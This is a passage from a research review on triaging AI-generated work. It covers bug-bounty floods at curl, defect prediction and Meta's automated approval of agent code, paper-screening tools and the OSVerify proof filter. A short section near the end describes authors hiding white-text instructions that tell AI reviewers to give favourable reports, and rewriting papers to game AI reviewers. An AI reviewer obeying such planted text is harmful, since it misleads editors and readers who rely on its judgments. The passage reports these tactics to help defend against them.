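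Analysts could also read the filter's reasons, but a reason can sound convincing without proving much. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which tests language models as evaluators of reports from security operations centres, describes reports with this defect. A report may call an alert a false positive because it "poses no issue" or because the affected product is not in use, without giving concrete evidence about the organisation's systems. A hurried analyst could easily accept similar reasons from an AI filter.

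Independent evidence from working centres is scarce, partly because their data are sensitive. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) used data from a real corporation, but only the paper's authors may see the data, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### AI-written bug reports

Software projects that invite outsiders to report security flaws have already received many AI-generated reports. One is curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. From 2019 it ran a *bug bounty*, which paid for valid reports. The program led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published the figures in *The pressure* and earlier posts on his blog. More than 15% of reports used to be confirmed, but from the start of 2025 the share fell below 5%. In one week that December, according to Stenberg's weekly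 email, the project received twelve reports through its bounty platform and had confirmed none. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026.

Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025) quotes Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop" and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. Even if obvious AI writing had been filtered out, someone would still have had to read the remaining reports, roughly 75% of the total, to learn that they were not genuine vulnerabilities.

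The quality of the reports then recovered. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 2026 almost every report involved AI, yet 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities and many others identified ordinary bugs. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and the share confirmed as vulnerabilities had tripled, so the team was receiving roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. For each one, it must write a patch, trace when the flaw appeared and publish an advisory. False alarms were no longer the main burden, but Stenberg described spending almost all his working days on reports and worrying about his colleagues' health. A research group whose agents improve could face the same situation, so it should set aside time for using valid results as well as for rejecting invalid ones.

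It is unclear why the quality recovered. Stenberg suspected that bounties had attracted bad reports, but curl also changed reporting platforms twice in early 2026, and AI tools improved. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, did not see a similar rise in reports during 2025, so bounties can't be the whole explanation.

The project now plans to triage by severity. From 26 October 2026, it wants reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities publicly and use the private channel only for high and critical ones. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl's last high-severity vulnerability dated from October 2023, so the change should take most valid reports out of the private queue. The plan depends on reporters judging severity correctly, because attackers could see a serious flaw filed publicly by mistake before a fix was ready.

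Google has had less success with its open-source bounty. In March 2026 it began demanding stronger proof for some reports, such as a reproduction of the bug in its testing system, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting vulnerability reports for its open-source products through the programme. ITPro's *This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions* (2026) quotes Google's explanation that "the vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google gave no counts, so its share of valid reports can't be compared with curl's. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, also paused new reports, according to SecurityWeek.

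A pause protects the staff but also shuts out valid reports. Unlike Google, a research group can tell its own agents to produce less.

### What logs and surveys leave out

Curl's figures are unusually informative because the team investigates each report and records a verdict, while most alert logs contain only the user's response. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Users overrode 95% of the alerts and gave no reason for 37.7%. The researchers assessed only 307 alerts for appropriateness.

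Asking prescribers for a reason when they override an alert often adds little information. According to a summary of Grizzle, Mahmood and Ko (2007), *Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts*, 53% of providers gave no clinical justification. O'Sullivan and colleagues note that the most common reasons, such as "will monitor", reveal little about fatigue.

Interviews explain overrides better than logs do. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a clinician described dismissing an alert because it appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Moving that alert to a later step might help more than rewording it. Some participants also said useless alerts caused them less fatigue because they had stopped relying on those alerts. A log would show these participants overriding nearly every alert, and a researcher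 might wrongly conclude that they were fatigued.

Surveys are poor at measuring how often something happens, because people estimate from memory and those with complaints may be more likely to answer. An opinion article in the Observer reports a vendor survey of 154 American market research professionals for Knit's AI Trust Index. Ninety per cent said they spent about seven hours a week fixing AI outputs before senior leaders saw them. This suggests that checking AI-generated research is already a burden, but it doesn't show how many outputs were wrong or how many errors respondents missed.

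A research group can collect information that both logs and surveys lack by having a colleague recheck a random sample of dismissed warnings, just as it would sample unread results. If some of those warnings pointed to real errors, the colleague can ask the readers why they dismissed them while they still remember.

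## Back-tests and field studies of defect prediction in code review

Programmers usually have a colleague read a change before they add it to a shared program, a step called *code review*. *Defect prediction* estimates which files or changes contain faults, so reviewers can focus on them. Researchers mostly assess it with back-tests on old project records, but Google and Meta have also tried it with programmers at work.

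### Tracing faults back to changes

A model needs past examples of faulty and sound changes. Programmers rarely record that a change introduced a fault, but they do record repairs, so researchers work backwards from those. The usual method is SZZ, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, describe its three steps:

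1. Search the descriptions of changes for words such as "bug" or "fixed", and for the numbers of bug reports.
2. Check the bug database to confirm that the change really was a repair.
3. Find the lines that the repair altered and the earlier change that last touched them. Label that earlier change as faulty.

If a programmer writes a faulty line in March, a colleague adjusts its spacing in May, and someone repairs it in June, the method will trace the fault to the harmless change in May. If the fault was a missing line, the repair only adds code, so there is no old line to trace. The errors that every AI reviewer missed in Litvak's test were also omissions.

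The labels depend heavily on the second step. Kamei and colleagues labelled 5% of changes to Mozilla's software as faulty, while an earlier study that skipped this step labelled 29.9%, though it also used a much smaller sample. Programmers' habits also affect the labels. Boyter (2015), in *Issues with Google's Bug Prediction Algorithm*, notes that some teams record new features as bug fixes. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) found biased records even in an IBM project with strict rules and automatic links between bug reports and code. A faulty change that nobody has repaired enters the training data as sound, which is the selective labels problem again.

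### Predicting faulty changes

Kamei and colleagues studied more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. They measured 14 features of each change:

| Kind | Features |
|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted, length of the files beforehand |
| Spread | Number of subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the change is spread across files |
| Purpose | Whether the change repairs a fault |
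| History | Number of earlier developers, time since the files last changed, number of separate earlier changes |
| Experience | The author's earlier changes in total, recently, and in the same subsystem |

They used entropy to measure how evenly a change's modified lines were spread across files. If a change alters 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files, its entropy is 1.46 bits, or 92% of the maximum for three files. A change concentrated in one file would score close to zero.

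The relationship between some features and fault risk varied by project. More experienced authors were less likely to introduce faults in three open-source projects but more likely to do so in two others and in one commercial project. One possible reason for the higher risk is that experienced programmers get the hardest code.

The model combined these features into a probability and flagged any change above 50%. On average, it caught 64% of faulty changes, and 34% of the changes it flagged were faulty. A typical open-source project in the study had 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were faulty. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, including 1.3 faulty ones. It most often missed faults in changes that touched few files or did not repair anything.

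The 50% was not a calibrated probability, because Kamei and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of faulty and sound changes. In a project where 20% of changes are faulty, a score of 50% would mean a risk of only about 20%. They also tested the model by cross-validation, training on nine-tenths of the changes and predicting the rest. This meant it could learn from changes made after the ones it was predicting, which a model in actual use can't do. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites later research by McIntosh and Kamei showing that models get worse over time because the features of faulty changes shift.

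### Counting the reviewers' work

Large changes are more likely to contain a fault, but they also take longer to read. Suppose a project has 10 changes of 1,000 lines, each with a 60% chance of being faulty, and 200 changes of 50 lines, each with a 10% chance. On average, 26 of the 210 changes are faulty. A model that flags the 10 large ones will be right 60% of the time, almost five times the base rate.

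Now suppose the reviewers can read only 4,000 of the 20,000 lines. If they follow the model, they will read four large changes, of which 2.4 will be faulty on average. Choosing changes at random would give them about 5.2 faulty changes, and reading 80 small changes would give them 8.

*Effort-aware* measures take this into account by asking how many faulty changes reviewers would meet for a fixed amount of work. Kamei and colleagues used the number of changed lines as the measure of work and gave reviewers 20% of the total. They then built a second model to predict

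R(x) = Y(x) / Effort(x),

where Y(x) is 1 if change x is faulty and 0 if it is not. Ranking by R puts the changes with the most expected faults per line first.

| Ranking | Faulty changes found, open source | Faulty changes found, commercial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance of a fault | 5% | 8% |
| Random | 20% | 20% |
| Expected faults per line | 28% | 43% |

The effort-aware model found 35% of faulty changes on average across all the projects, but for Mozilla it did worse than random reading at every level of effort tested. The usual method, ranking changes by their probability of a fault, did far worse than random in both groups, even though the same features had given a respectable sensitivity of 64%.

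Ranking by R applies the value-per-hour rule from the theory section and assumes that every fault does equal harm. Kamei and colleagues made that assumption because the severity ratings in bug reports were unreliable. In the invented example, reviewers should read the large changes instead if their faults do more than 3.3 times as much harm as those in the small changes. Line counts also leave out the time it takes to understand what a change is for. If understanding each change's purpose takes as long as reading 140 lines, the small changes lose their advantage.

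Yang and colleagues (2016) used the same data to argue that reviewers may not need a trained model. They ranked changes by single features, such as the length of the files before the change, with the shortest first. These *unsupervised* rankings need no labels, and they reported that several found more faulty changes than the trained models. Fu and Menzies (2017) repeated the analysis but found that the simple rankings varied so much in quality that someone would need labelled data to choose a good one. They also found that trained models did better in project-by-project comparisons.

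Both sides measured work in lines, which favours any ranking that puts small changes first, so their results do not show which method would save reviewers the most time. They still provide an easily computed baseline for any trained score to beat.

### Google's warnings

A Google engineering post, copied on a blog as *What's the problem?* (2011), describes a simple predictor that ranked files by how many bug-fixing changes they had. Programmers saw a warning during code review if a file was in the top 10%. Google chose this method because it was easy to explain and research had found it almost as good as much more resource-intensive ones.

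*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports that deploying bug prediction across Google produced no identifiable change in developers' behaviour. Peters (2013), in a review with the same title, says the researchers had first shown volunteer programmers the output of existing algorithms and asked what would make it useful. The programmers wanted to know why the software had flagged a file, cared most about files causing trouble now, and wanted a message they could act on. The new tool gave more weight to recent repairs and had an obvious rationale, but developers could not tell from its warnings what to do.

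Google switched the warnings off, and one of the researchers later explained the failure in a reply that Boyter quotes. Some programmers already knew which files were troublesome, and the others learned nothing that helped them improve the code. The warning stayed even after a programmer fixed the fault, because the file still had a history of recent bugs. Google also had tools that pointed to specific problems, and the researcher wrote that "we risked drowning out those useful signals with this one".

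The predictions themselves may have been reasonably good. The same researcher said the underlying algorithm did well when developers judged whether it had found bad code, and suggested using it to decide which automatic tests to run first. Some teams found the reports useful for choosing code to reorganise. In a back-test, a flagged file counts as a success if it contains a fault, but at Google somebody still had to find the fault.

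### Extra review for risky changes at Meta

Meta's *Diff Risk Score* uses a language model trained on past code changes, or diffs, to estimate the chance that a new one will cause a production incident, such as an outage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) describes its use during *code freezes*, periods when a company normally blocks all changes. Changes above a risk threshold stay blocked, and their authors can rework them, wait, or ask managers for an exception. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes an unnamed large company that has also replaced blanket freezes with risk scores. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Prime Video, reports that features of the change alone help predict risk, so a score can work on a new project with no history.

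*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a more active warning at Meta, covering 15,794 changes from the riskiest 5%. For half of them, software assigned an extra reviewer who knew the code, and engineers who tried to go ahead with their change without that person's approval had to give a reason. They could clear the warning by getting approval, adding a way to switch the change off safely, or reworking it until its risk score fell.

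Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on changes in the treatment group, and authors abandoned 13% more changes. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 10%. Total processing time rose by less than 0.5%.

These warnings changed behaviour, unlike Google's, probably because they named a person to ask and could be cleared. But the trial did not report whether incidents fell. Developers may have abandoned some sound changes to avoid dealing with the warnings, and a lower risk score is weak evidence of safety if they rewrote code to lower it. More comments are also only an indirect sign of a better review.

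### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta also uses the score to decide which changes need no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the growth. The share that people reviewed within 24 hours was falling. The company's response, called RADAR, sends changes through several filters:

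1. Rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to financial reporting law, and automated sources that Meta has not vetted.
2. The risk score must be low enough. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, compared with 20% for most AI sources and 50% for those with a good record.
3. A language model reads the change. It must classify every part as safe, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
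4. Automated changes that pass wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them.

Human-written changes that pass the first three filters can go live immediately and be reviewed by a human afterwards, and those that also pass stricter checks can skip that review. For automated changes that follow fixed rules and involve no language model, Meta vets the rule once instead of reviewing each change. A research group could do the same with a script that produces hundreds of similar analyses.

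RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. Programmers later undid these changes at one-third the rate of other changes, and their incident rate was one-fiftieth as high. Meta's experts examined each incident and concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These figures show that RADAR selects safe changes, but they don't show that removing human review is harmless. Deleting unused code rarely causes an outage, whether or not a person reviews it. To measure what human review adds, Meta would have to send a random half of the eligible changes to reviewers. Even then, there might be too few incidents to compare the two groups. The paper gives no absolute rates, but if 1 in 1,000 ordinary changes caused an incident, RADAR's rate would be 1 in 50,000, or about 7 incidents among all 331,720 changes. Undone changes are more common, but people may notice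 fewer problems in code that nobody has read.

Adams and colleagues also report that safety held up when Meta relaxed one threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But the safety ratios they publish for this comparison are the same as those for the whole rollout, so outsiders can't see how safety fared after the threshold was relaxed.

Meta also judges each set of instructions for its code-writing agent by its record. To qualify, a set must have caused no incidents in 60 days, among other conditions. A source with a clean record can still cause many incidents if its output is high. If its true incident rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of producing 300 changes without an incident. Meta lets some proven sources deploy up to 2,000 changes a day, which at a 1% incident rate would cause 20 incidents daily.

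### Scores trained on human-written code

Few, if any, published studies directly test whether a defect predictor trained on human-written code still works on AI-written code, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that the two kinds of code have systematically different defects, and that AI-written code more often contained certain high-risk security flaws, such as passwords written directly into the program. Some of the predictor's features, such as the author's experience, may also lose their meaning. A predictor would treat an agent's account with 10,000 earlier changes as highly experienced, even if the company had replaced the agent's underlying model last week.

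Evidence from transfer between projects also suggests caution. Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues (2015), in *Studying Just-in-Time Defect Prediction Using Cross-Project Models*, found that models trained on one project work best on another when researchers choose the training data carefully. Meta sets different thresholds for human and automated sources, but Adams and colleagues do not report the score's accuracy separately for each. They add that programmers also submit AI-assisted code under their own names, which would make the comparison difficult.

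### Ranking experiments without a record of fixes

Back-tests of defect prediction assume that a reviewer who opens a faulty change will find the fault. Finding the fault was hard at Google because warnings flagged whole files rather than specific places in them. For an AI-generated analysis, a useful warning would identify the suspicious step and the check needed to resolve the suspicion, such as "the test set shares 40 rows with the training set; rerun without them".

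A risk score would be harder to train for experiments than for code. Faulty code often breaks something, and the fix provides a label, but a wrong conclusion may never break anything and so never get corrected. When someone does correct a result, the group should record which earlier step caused the error. These records will mostly cover results that people use, so the group also needs labels from reading randomly chosen experiments.

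Such labels accumulate slowly. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten errors per feature, so a model with 14 features needs at least 140. If 5% of results are wrong and staff spend all their time on 100 random readings a week, collecting that many will take about 28 weeks, even if they recognise every error. By then the agents will probably have changed. A new group would do better to start with a ranking that needs no training, based on the harm an error could do and the time a check takes. It can then use its random readings to test whether a trained score improves on that ranking.

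Letting low-risk results through unread is also riskier in research than at Meta, where engineers monitor new code and can quickly undo a change. A research group that copies the practice needs its own way to undo mistakes. It could mark unread results as provisional and keep a list of the work that uses them, so that it can withdraw that work if a result turns out to be wrong.

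## Hand checks of papers flagged by screening software

Journals and volunteer investigators use software to decide which papers to check by hand. Some of its flags concern arithmetic that anyone can confirm in a minute, but an editor may never be able to confirm a flag based only on a statistical resemblance to fraudulent papers.

### Checking the arithmetic

*Statcheck* is a program that finds statistical tests in a paper's text and recalculates their p-values, much as Bakker and Wicherts did for psychology papers. Suppose a paper reports a t-statistic of 1.90 with 28 degrees of freedom and p = 0.03. The usual two-sided test gives 0.07, so the reported p-value looks like an error that changes whether the result is significant. A reader might find that the authors used a one-sided test, for which 0.03 is correct.

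*GRIM*, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", tests whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 22 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the paper gives an average of 4.38. That implies a total of 96.36, but the total must be a whole number. A total of 96 gives 4.36 and 97 gives 4.41, so 4.38 is impossible for 22 people. But if one person skipped the question, the other 21 could have a total of 92, and 92/21 rounds to 4.38. The mistake would then be in the reported number of people. For averages with two decimal places, the test is useless once there are 100 people or more, because every average becomes possible.

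A research group could run both checks on every AI-generated analysis, but a pass would be little evidence that the analysis is sound. Someone who invents 22 ratings and averages them correctly will pass GRIM, and so will an agent that runs the wrong analysis and copies its output accurately.

### Images, odd phrases and retracted references

Image-checking software looks for figures, or parts of figures, that appear more than once, including rotated or cropped copies. A person then has to decide whether each match has an innocent explanation, such as two panels that share a control sample. Volunteer experts have published lists of papers with manipulated images. These lists can't show how often the software is wrong, because they leave out the matches that turned out to be innocent.

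The *Problematic Paper Screener* searches for "tortured phrases", awkward substitutes for standard terms, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". It also finds papers that cite retracted work. Its creator has posted comments on more than 1,700 of these papers, asking readers to reassess them.

*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (Mohasel Arjomandi, 2026) tested the second signal on 10.5 million biomedical papers. The study recorded which papers cited work retracted by January 2024, then counted new retractions up to October 2026.

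| Retracted papers cited | Papers | Retracted later | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10,277,289 | 3,640 | 0.035% |
| One | 187,735 | 502 | 0.27% |
| Two or more | 30,826 | 181 | 0.59% |

Papers that cited retracted work were about nine times as likely to be retracted as papers that didn't. Journals still retracted only 0.3% of the citing papers, and 84% of the papers later retracted had cited no retracted work. Journals retracted nine of the 1,000 papers that cited the most retracted work. Many of the 1,000 were review articles, which have long reference lists and are rarely retracted. Excluding reviews raised the number of retractions to 22, but Mohasel Arjomandi added that analysis after seeing the outcomes.

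Retraction is a poor substitute for a hand check. Journals can take years to retract a paper and never investigate many faulty ones, so the share of flagged papers with real problems is probably higher than 0.3%. Retractions also come in waves. When Mohasel Arjomandi moved the starting date back to September 2023, just before a series of mass retractions, ranking papers by their journal's past retraction rate put 68 later-retracted papers in the top 1,000, compared with one when the starting date was four months later.

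### Classifiers for paper mills

*Paper mills* are businesses that fabricate manuscripts for paying customers, often from templates. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to recognise these templates. The model gives each sentence of a paper's title and abstract a probability of coming from a paper mill, and software averages these probabilities.

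In the main test, the classifier flagged 87% of 3,094 suspected paper-mill papers and wrongly flagged 27 of 3,100 presumed genuine ones, a specificity of 99%. In a smaller test, the specificity was 96%. The researchers then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers, and the classifier flagged 261,245 (9.87%).

They did not check these flags by hand, so the share that are correct depends on assumptions. Scancar and colleagues estimate that about 30% would be false if 10% of cancer papers came from mills. They also cite an earlier estimate of 3% for biology and medicine as a whole. With a sensitivity of 87%, the positive predictive value would be:

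| Papers that really come from mills | Specificity 96% | Specificity 99% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3% | 40% | 73% |
| 10% | 71% | 91% |

Even these figures may be too high, because the presumed genuine papers weren't typical. In the main test, they came from Nordic institutions and four leading journals. The classifier may wrongly flag more of the genuine but formulaic papers in ordinary journals.

The classifier flagged 36% of cancer papers from Chinese institutions, compared with 2% of those from the United States. Scancar and colleagues acknowledge that it may have learned features of Chinese scientific writing. They take some reassurance from finding that Chinese papers made up 90% of the paper-mill papers the classifier missed but only 47% of the test papers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half of the test papers were from suspected mills and most of the others came from countries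 other than China, so around 90% of the mill papers were probably Chinese anyway. A better test would measure how often the classifier flags ordinary Chinese papers that experts have checked and found genuine.

Some evidence comes from papers that other researchers had already found suspicious. The classifier flagged 72% of 873 papers with wrong or unverifiable genetic sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those problems. But genuine papers can contain such errors too, so this doesn't show that 72% came from paper mills.

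### Language models that look for errors

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and contradictions, in 2,500 published AI papers. One model listed possible mistakes, and a second removed those it classified as false positives and marked any that might change a paper's results or mislead readers. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

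The researchers hand-checked all 316 flags in a sample of 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). Some false flags arose because the software that converted the papers to text dropped a square root sign or misread the indentation of an algorithm. Another arose because a paper used the letter Z for a quantity that usually has a different symbol.

Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but one invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results. The researchers judged 86 of the 263 to be substantive. The checker had marked 62 of those as substantive and the other 24 as minor, including a false claim about multiplying covariance matrices. A group that read only the flags marked substantive would have missed more than a quarter of the substantive mistakes the checker had found.

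The 83% may not apply to every flag. Bianchi and colleagues sampled only papers with at least one mistake that the checker marked as substantive, and they were judging their own tool. They didn't hand-check the 19 papers without flags. To estimate what the checker misses, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker caught 60% of them.

A yes-or-no flag does little for triage when 99.2% of papers get one. The checker reported substantive mistakes in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on where they were published. At those rates, a group with 1,000 results a week and time to read only 100 would still have 240 to 360 to read. It would have to rank them further, for example by how much other work depends on each one.

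*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three freely available models by asking them whether articles in eight journals contained "clear errors". These models were even less discriminating. One flagged almost every article, and another flagged over 90% of articles in six of the journals. The answers depended much more on the model than on the journal. Many of the articles may well contain small mistakes, but a reader can't check a "yes" that comes without the location and reason that Bianchi's checker gave for each flag.

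### From integrity checks to ranking by merit

Invented references and impossible averages are problems whatever a paper's scientific value. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, calls screening for such problems *integrity filtering* and distinguishes it from *epistemic filtering*, which is deciding which sound papers most deserve attention. She argues that developers often move from the first to the second without stating the assumptions this requires.

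A screening tool might rerun an analysis in many reasonable ways and favour papers whose result rarely changes. This assumes that all the versions answer the same question and don't share a flaw. If test data have leaked into a model's training data, for instance, the model may beat its rivals in every version. A real effect may also often fail to replicate because the studies are too small. Rewarding analyses that researchers planned in advance can penalise exploratory work.

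Hullman uses the value of information to show that a signal can help answer one question but not another. In her example, based on 100 psychology replications, a reviewer decides whether to flag a claim as fragile, and every correct decision is worth the same. The table shows how often the best decision is right.

| What the reviewer wants to know | No signals | Significance and replication result known |
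|---|---:|---:|
| Is the effect large compared with the study's random error? | 79.4% | 92.5% |
| Is the effect in the reported direction? | 78.3% | 78.3% |

The signals don't help with the second question. Whatever they show, the reported direction is more likely right than wrong, so the reviewer always trusts it. This assumes that trusting a wrong direction is as bad as flagging a right one. If it were much worse, the signals could be valuable.

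Hullman doesn't want journals to ban AI from peer review, but she asks developers to state what a signal measures, what it is supposed to reveal, which decision it should affect and how it could mislead. An AI research group could do the same for robustness or novelty before using either to decide which results to read.

*The Price of Submission* (Fourie, 2026) reviews two studies, one in economics and one in finance, which found that models could judge merit well enough to separate stronger papers from weaker ones. The economics study, by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, also found that authors' names and affiliations affected the scores when the model could see them. The finance study, by Newton and Riddiough, found that affiliation had little effect. Hiding names is a simple precaution while this disagreement remains. Newton and Riddiough also found that models scored the best papers conservatively,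 so a model that can reject weak papers may be less useful for choosing among excellent ones.

A recent commercial ranking shows how hard merit scores are to validate. Spichak's *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* reports that the company QED Science used AI agents to score preprints for originality and validity, and in July 2026 published a list of what it called the top 1%. The company then asked experts about 100 papers whose scores disagreed with where they were eventually published. It reported that the experts reached a confident verdict in 70 cases and agreed with the score in just over 64% of those, or about 45. This suggests that the score contains information that journal rank lacks. But the company ran the test itself, and a sample of only disagreements can't show how accurate the score is overall.

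Critics also objected that QED Science kept its code private and that research from Africa and South America was underrepresented. Prestigious American institutions did well, which the company's cofounder attributed to better funding and more established researchers. Readers can't tell from the ranking alone whether he is right or the score is biased. Independent experts could test this by judging papers from these and other institutions without seeing the authors' names or the scores.

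### Gaming the screen

Some authors have used hidden text, such as white text, to tell AI reviewers to give their manuscripts a favourable report. Fourie reports that Newton and Riddiough found such instructions had little effect on the scores in their tests. Before giving a paper to a model, journals can also remove any text that a human reader wouldn't see.

Using AI to rewrite a paper is harder to block. Hullman cites experiments by Baumann and colleagues in which such rewriting was enough to game AI reviewers. Baumann and colleagues want journals to stop using AI-generated reviews until the reviews can resist gaming and meet other conditions. Hullman replies that no reviewer relying on measurable signs of quality could resist gaming, so journals should expect authors to adapt and should decide which effects are acceptable.

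The number of cancer papers flagged by the classifier rose until 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to stop paper mills, that mills may have switched to new templates after generative AI spread, or that the database may not yet list all recent papers. If mills did change templates, the classifier would flag fewer of their papers even if the number of fakes had not fallen.

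### False flags and safeguards

If 30% of the classifier's flags are false, it flagged about 78,000 genuine cancer papers. An editor who treated a flag as proof could damage an honest researcher's career. Detectors of AI-written text carry a similar risk. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) notes that these detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often, and finds that a single new model release can make the detectors unreliable. They would not help a group triage its agents' work, since AI wrote all of it.

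Three journals are testing the paper-mill classifier on new submissions. Editors use it alongside other tools, make the final decision themselves, and reject a paper only after finding serious integrity problems. They don't tell authors about a flag, because that could help mills change their templates. But an honest author who doesn't know about a mistaken flag can't correct it. Editors could reduce this problem by showing authors the specific evidence they found, such as an incorrect cell line, without revealing the score.

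Human decisions don't remove the risk entirely. Hullman warns that editors who lack time or expertise may rely too heavily on a flag. Hiding the flags and mixing in unflagged papers would help with this too. A research group can reasonably flag more results than a journal, because a false flag on an agent's work wastes reading time but doesn't imply that anyone committed fraud.

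## Benchmark tests of AI filters for AI-generated results

The screening tools in the previous section mostly check papers that people wrote. Researchers have also started to test filters on AI-generated proofs whose validity they know, so they can count how many invalid and valid proofs a filter removes.

### Finding errors and judging them separately

The one-sided verification described in the first section needs a filter that rarely discards valid results. In October 2026, Nie and colleagues at Stanford University published one called OSVerify. It relies on the idea that judging one suspected error is easier than searching a whole proof for errors, so it separates the two jobs:

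1. A language model splits the proof into two parts and then splits each part again, unless a part is too small to divide.
2. The model searches the whole proof, and then each part, for possible errors. It can always see the full proof, so it doesn't have to judge a passage out of context.
3. A validator, usually the same model with different instructions, examines each suspected error 16 times. Each time, it classes the error as not real, minor or substantial, meaning that it invalidates the proof.
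4. The proof's score is the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one suspected error receives. OSVerify rejects the proof if this score reaches a threshold.

If p(e) is the chance that the validator calls error e substantial, the score is the maximum of p(e) over all the suspected errors, or zero if there are none. Suppose a proof has three suspected errors, which receive 2, 5 and 15 of the 16 votes. Its score is 15/16, or 0.94, although the average is 0.46. The maximum makes sense because one fatal error is enough to invalidate a proof. But each false suspicion adds another chance of rejecting a valid proof. If a valid proof attracts 10 false suspicions, and each independently has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold, the filter will reject the proof almost 10% of the time.

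Nie and colleagues offer some evidence that the split helps. On research-level proofs, one model had an AUROC of 0.68 when it judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged individual suspected errors. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because people labelled the proofs, while a stronger AI model labelled the suspected errors.

### How much reading OSVerify saves

Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with *voting*, in which a model judges the whole proof 16 times and the share of rejections is the score. They report the *true negative rate* (TNR), the share of invalid solutions that a filter rejects, and the *false negative rate* (FNR), the share of valid solutions that it rejects. These are the TNRs for one model, gpt-oss-120b, when the FNR could be at most 5%:

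| Benchmark | Invalid solutions | Valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Putnam100 (competition problems) | 58 | 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 163 | 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 59 | 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The last column shows results with a validator trained on 1,687 suspected errors from other problems. A second model, gpt-5-mini, gave a similar gain on the research problems, from 42.6% with voting to 60.0% with OSVerify.

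The first section's formula converts these rates into the number of reviews needed for each valid result kept. If 2% of solutions are valid and the FNR is 5%, OSVerify's research-level TNR of 58.0% gives 1 + (0.98 × 0.42) / (0.02 × 0.95), or about 23 reviews. Voting would take 34, and reading without a filter would take 50. In a week with 1,000 proofs, of which 20 are valid, both filters would pass 19 valid proofs, but OSVerify would also pass about 412 invalid ones and voting about 628. Both totals are far more than the 100 proofs that staff can read.

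When Nie and colleagues increased the number of whole-proof judgments from 16 to 64, voting did no better on Putnam100 or on the research problems. Extra votes measure one model's judgment more precisely, but they don't correct it when it is wrong. On the research problems, a stricter rule that rejected a proof after a single negative vote lost more than 10% of the valid solutions with both models. A single objection is a poor reason to discard a result when looking for discoveries, though it can be a good reason to send the result to a reader to check for errors.

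OSVerify searches a proof for possible errors and then uses a validator to confirm them, so it can't reject a proof for an error that the search misses. On Hard2Verify, it passed about 15% of the invalid solutions. The validator had already confirmed nearly all the fatal errors that the search found, so training it further couldn't help.

### Would the 5% limit hold in practice?

For their main results, Nie and colleagues set thresholds on the same solutions they used for evaluation. For each limit, they tried every threshold and reported the highest TNR that met it. A research group can't set thresholds this way because it doesn't know in advance which of its new proofs are valid.

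The 5% limit is also checked on only 35 valid research-level solutions, so it allows the filter to reject just one. Rejecting one in 35 is consistent with a true rejection rate of valid solutions as high as about 13%. The published error ranges don't include this uncertainty, because they describe only how the results vary when the models vote again on the same solutions.

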